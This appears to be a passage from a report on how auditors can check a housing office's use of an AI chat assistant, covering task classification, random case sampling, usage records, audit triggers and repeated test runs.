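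A related objection comes from safety engineering. Engineers who assess an automated car usually start from its operating domain, the conditions in which it can drive itself, for example on motorways, in daylight and below 60 km/h. They can test the car across that range and treat everything else as unsupported. An assistant that answers any question has no such domain, so nobody can say how much testing would be enough.

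The office can define a narrower domain of its own, for example "summaries of English files of up to 40 pages", and test the assistant on 50 past files. But unlike a car's self-driving system, which can switch off outside its domain, a chat assistant will usually attempt a 90-page file in Polish. Unless the office's software blocks such requests, the limits depend on staff, who may forget or ignore them.

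### Checking the process, the result or both

An auditor can't examine every use, so she needs a way to choose which ones to examine. In *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, Doshi and Moore (2025) propose a Task Audit Matrix, which sorts tasks by what the recipient of the work has to check. They use "audit" to mean the recipient's check, so an outside auditor has to adapt the matrix. The last column of the table below applies it to the housing office.

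| Type of task | What needs checking | Doshi and Moore's example | Possible use in the housing office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open exchange | Neither process nor result | Casual conversation | Chatting about how to organise a busy week |
| Verifiable application | Result | Ideas for a writing task | Finding the page with a doctor's letter |
| Process exploration | Process | Learning to negotiate from an AI adviser | Learning how to weigh arrears against an eviction notice |
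| Expert application | Both | Data analysis | Drafting the reasons for a refusal |

The auditor could begin with the last type, in which a result may look sound but come from a faulty process. For example, a draft refusal might be correct even though it applies another city's income limit, and the next caseworker to reuse its wording would then refuse a household that qualifies.

The type depends on what the person does with the answer. A question about mould is open exchange if the caseworker is curious, and an expert application if she is about to refuse someone. Summaries are also harder to classify than they seem. A caseworker can check each sentence in a summary against the file, but she can only find out what is missing by reading the whole file, which makes the summary unnecessary.

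Doshi and Moore stress that people can check work only if they already have the relevant knowledge and skills, and that using AI as a substitute makes it harder to develop them. A caseworker who has drafted every refusal with an AI assistant since her first week may be responsible for a check she can't carry out.

The need for checking is one of eight dimensions in Doshi and Moore's wider framework, which they use to suggest why two studies reached different results. In one, AI ideas, which needed little checking, helped the least creative story writers most. In the other, AI advice mainly benefited the strongest entrepreneurs, who could judge whether it was sound. The tasks and AI systems also differed, so the need for checking is only part of their explanation. Doshi and Moore present the matrix as part of a starting framework and don't test whether people who use it choose better checks.

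### Repairs

Auditors can adapt their methods in at least five ways. Researchers have tested parts of some of these adaptations, but mostly for other purposes.

An auditor can start from the decision by taking one refusal, listing the facts it depended on and asking the caseworker where she learned each of them. The eviction date might come from the landlord's letter, a phone call or a summary. The auditor can then find an AI assistant without asking "Do you use AI?", whichever product the caseworker used. The inquiries into the football ban worked in roughly this direction, from a decision back to a Copilot search, although they had powers that an ordinary auditor lacks. Work domain analysis suits this approach because it begins with what the work must achieve. Vicente reports early evidence that cognitive work analysis can handle problems of industrial scale. But Naikar notes that its applications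 beyond interface design still lack empirical evaluation, and those applications helped people design systems rather than audit them.

The office can limit the assistant to certain tasks or make it available only after the caseworker has saved her own note. This brings the open assistant closer to a fixed step, to which the older methods apply. Naikar distinguishes between impossible and unacceptable behaviour. Software that withholds the assistant until the note is saved makes early use of it impossible, while a rule in the manual only makes it unacceptable. Even the software doesn't cover private phones, and Furniss warns that people work around safeguards, often for good operational reasons.

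Everett and colleagues' trial of doctors tested whether the order of judging matters, but it couldn't show whether judging first protects people from bad advice. Naikar also reports controlled experiments in which ecological interfaces, which display a system's constraints to its operators, led to better performance than existing interfaces for many types of system. This doesn't show that limits on a chat assistant improve decisions.

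**Sample cases.** The auditor picks cases at random and reconstructs each one with the caseworker soon after the decision. If caseworkers used an assistant in 5% of decisions, a sample of 60 would miss it entirely with a probability of

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If the auditor finds no use of the assistant in 60 cases, she can be fairly confident that the true share is below about 5%, or 50 applications a year. This assumes that she recognises every use in those cases. If she recognises only half, the chance of finding nothing when the true share is 5% rises to 0.975⁶⁰ ≈ 0.22. The statistics of random sampling are well established, but it is not well established how reliably an auditor can detect an assistant's help in a finished case.

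Caseworkers could record which AI outputs they saw and where each one went in a field in the case record. This takes little effort, but staff may forget or have reasons not to admit their use. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) developed short interviews with audio support that could make such questions easier to answer. But they asked which tasks workers want AI agents to take over or assist with, so their results don't show how accurately people report what they already do.

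The auditor can check the records against her sample. If she finds AI use in 18 of 60 cases, and caseworkers recorded only six of those 18, the records capture about a third of the use she can detect. If they contain 100 uses for the year, the true number is probably around 300 or higher, though such a small sample allows only a rough estimate.

The office can decide in advance which changes will trigger a new audit, such as a new model version, a new function, a change in the grant rules or an increase in cases per caseworker. Woods and Dekker's argument supports this, since any of these changes could alter the work. But it doesn't establish which triggers would catch the changes that matter. The provider may also update a model without telling the office.

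Running the same closed files through the assistant every month is a partial safeguard. Its summaries vary between runs, so a single comparison proves little. If it omits the eviction date in one of ten summaries before an update and four of ten afterwards, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the office needs many more runs. These runs test only the assistant, and the auditor still has to find out whether caseworkers notice when the date is missing.

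Repeated audits take less work if each auditor can build on earlier audits. Flach, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Integrated Constraint Evaluation*, describe a system for archiving the products of work analysis, partly because people who didn't help to produce them may find them hard to use. The housing office could store each map with its date, the model version and the names of the people who supplied the information. When the manager raises the number of cases in September, the next auditor can check the parts of the map that depend on how much time caseworkers have to read each file.
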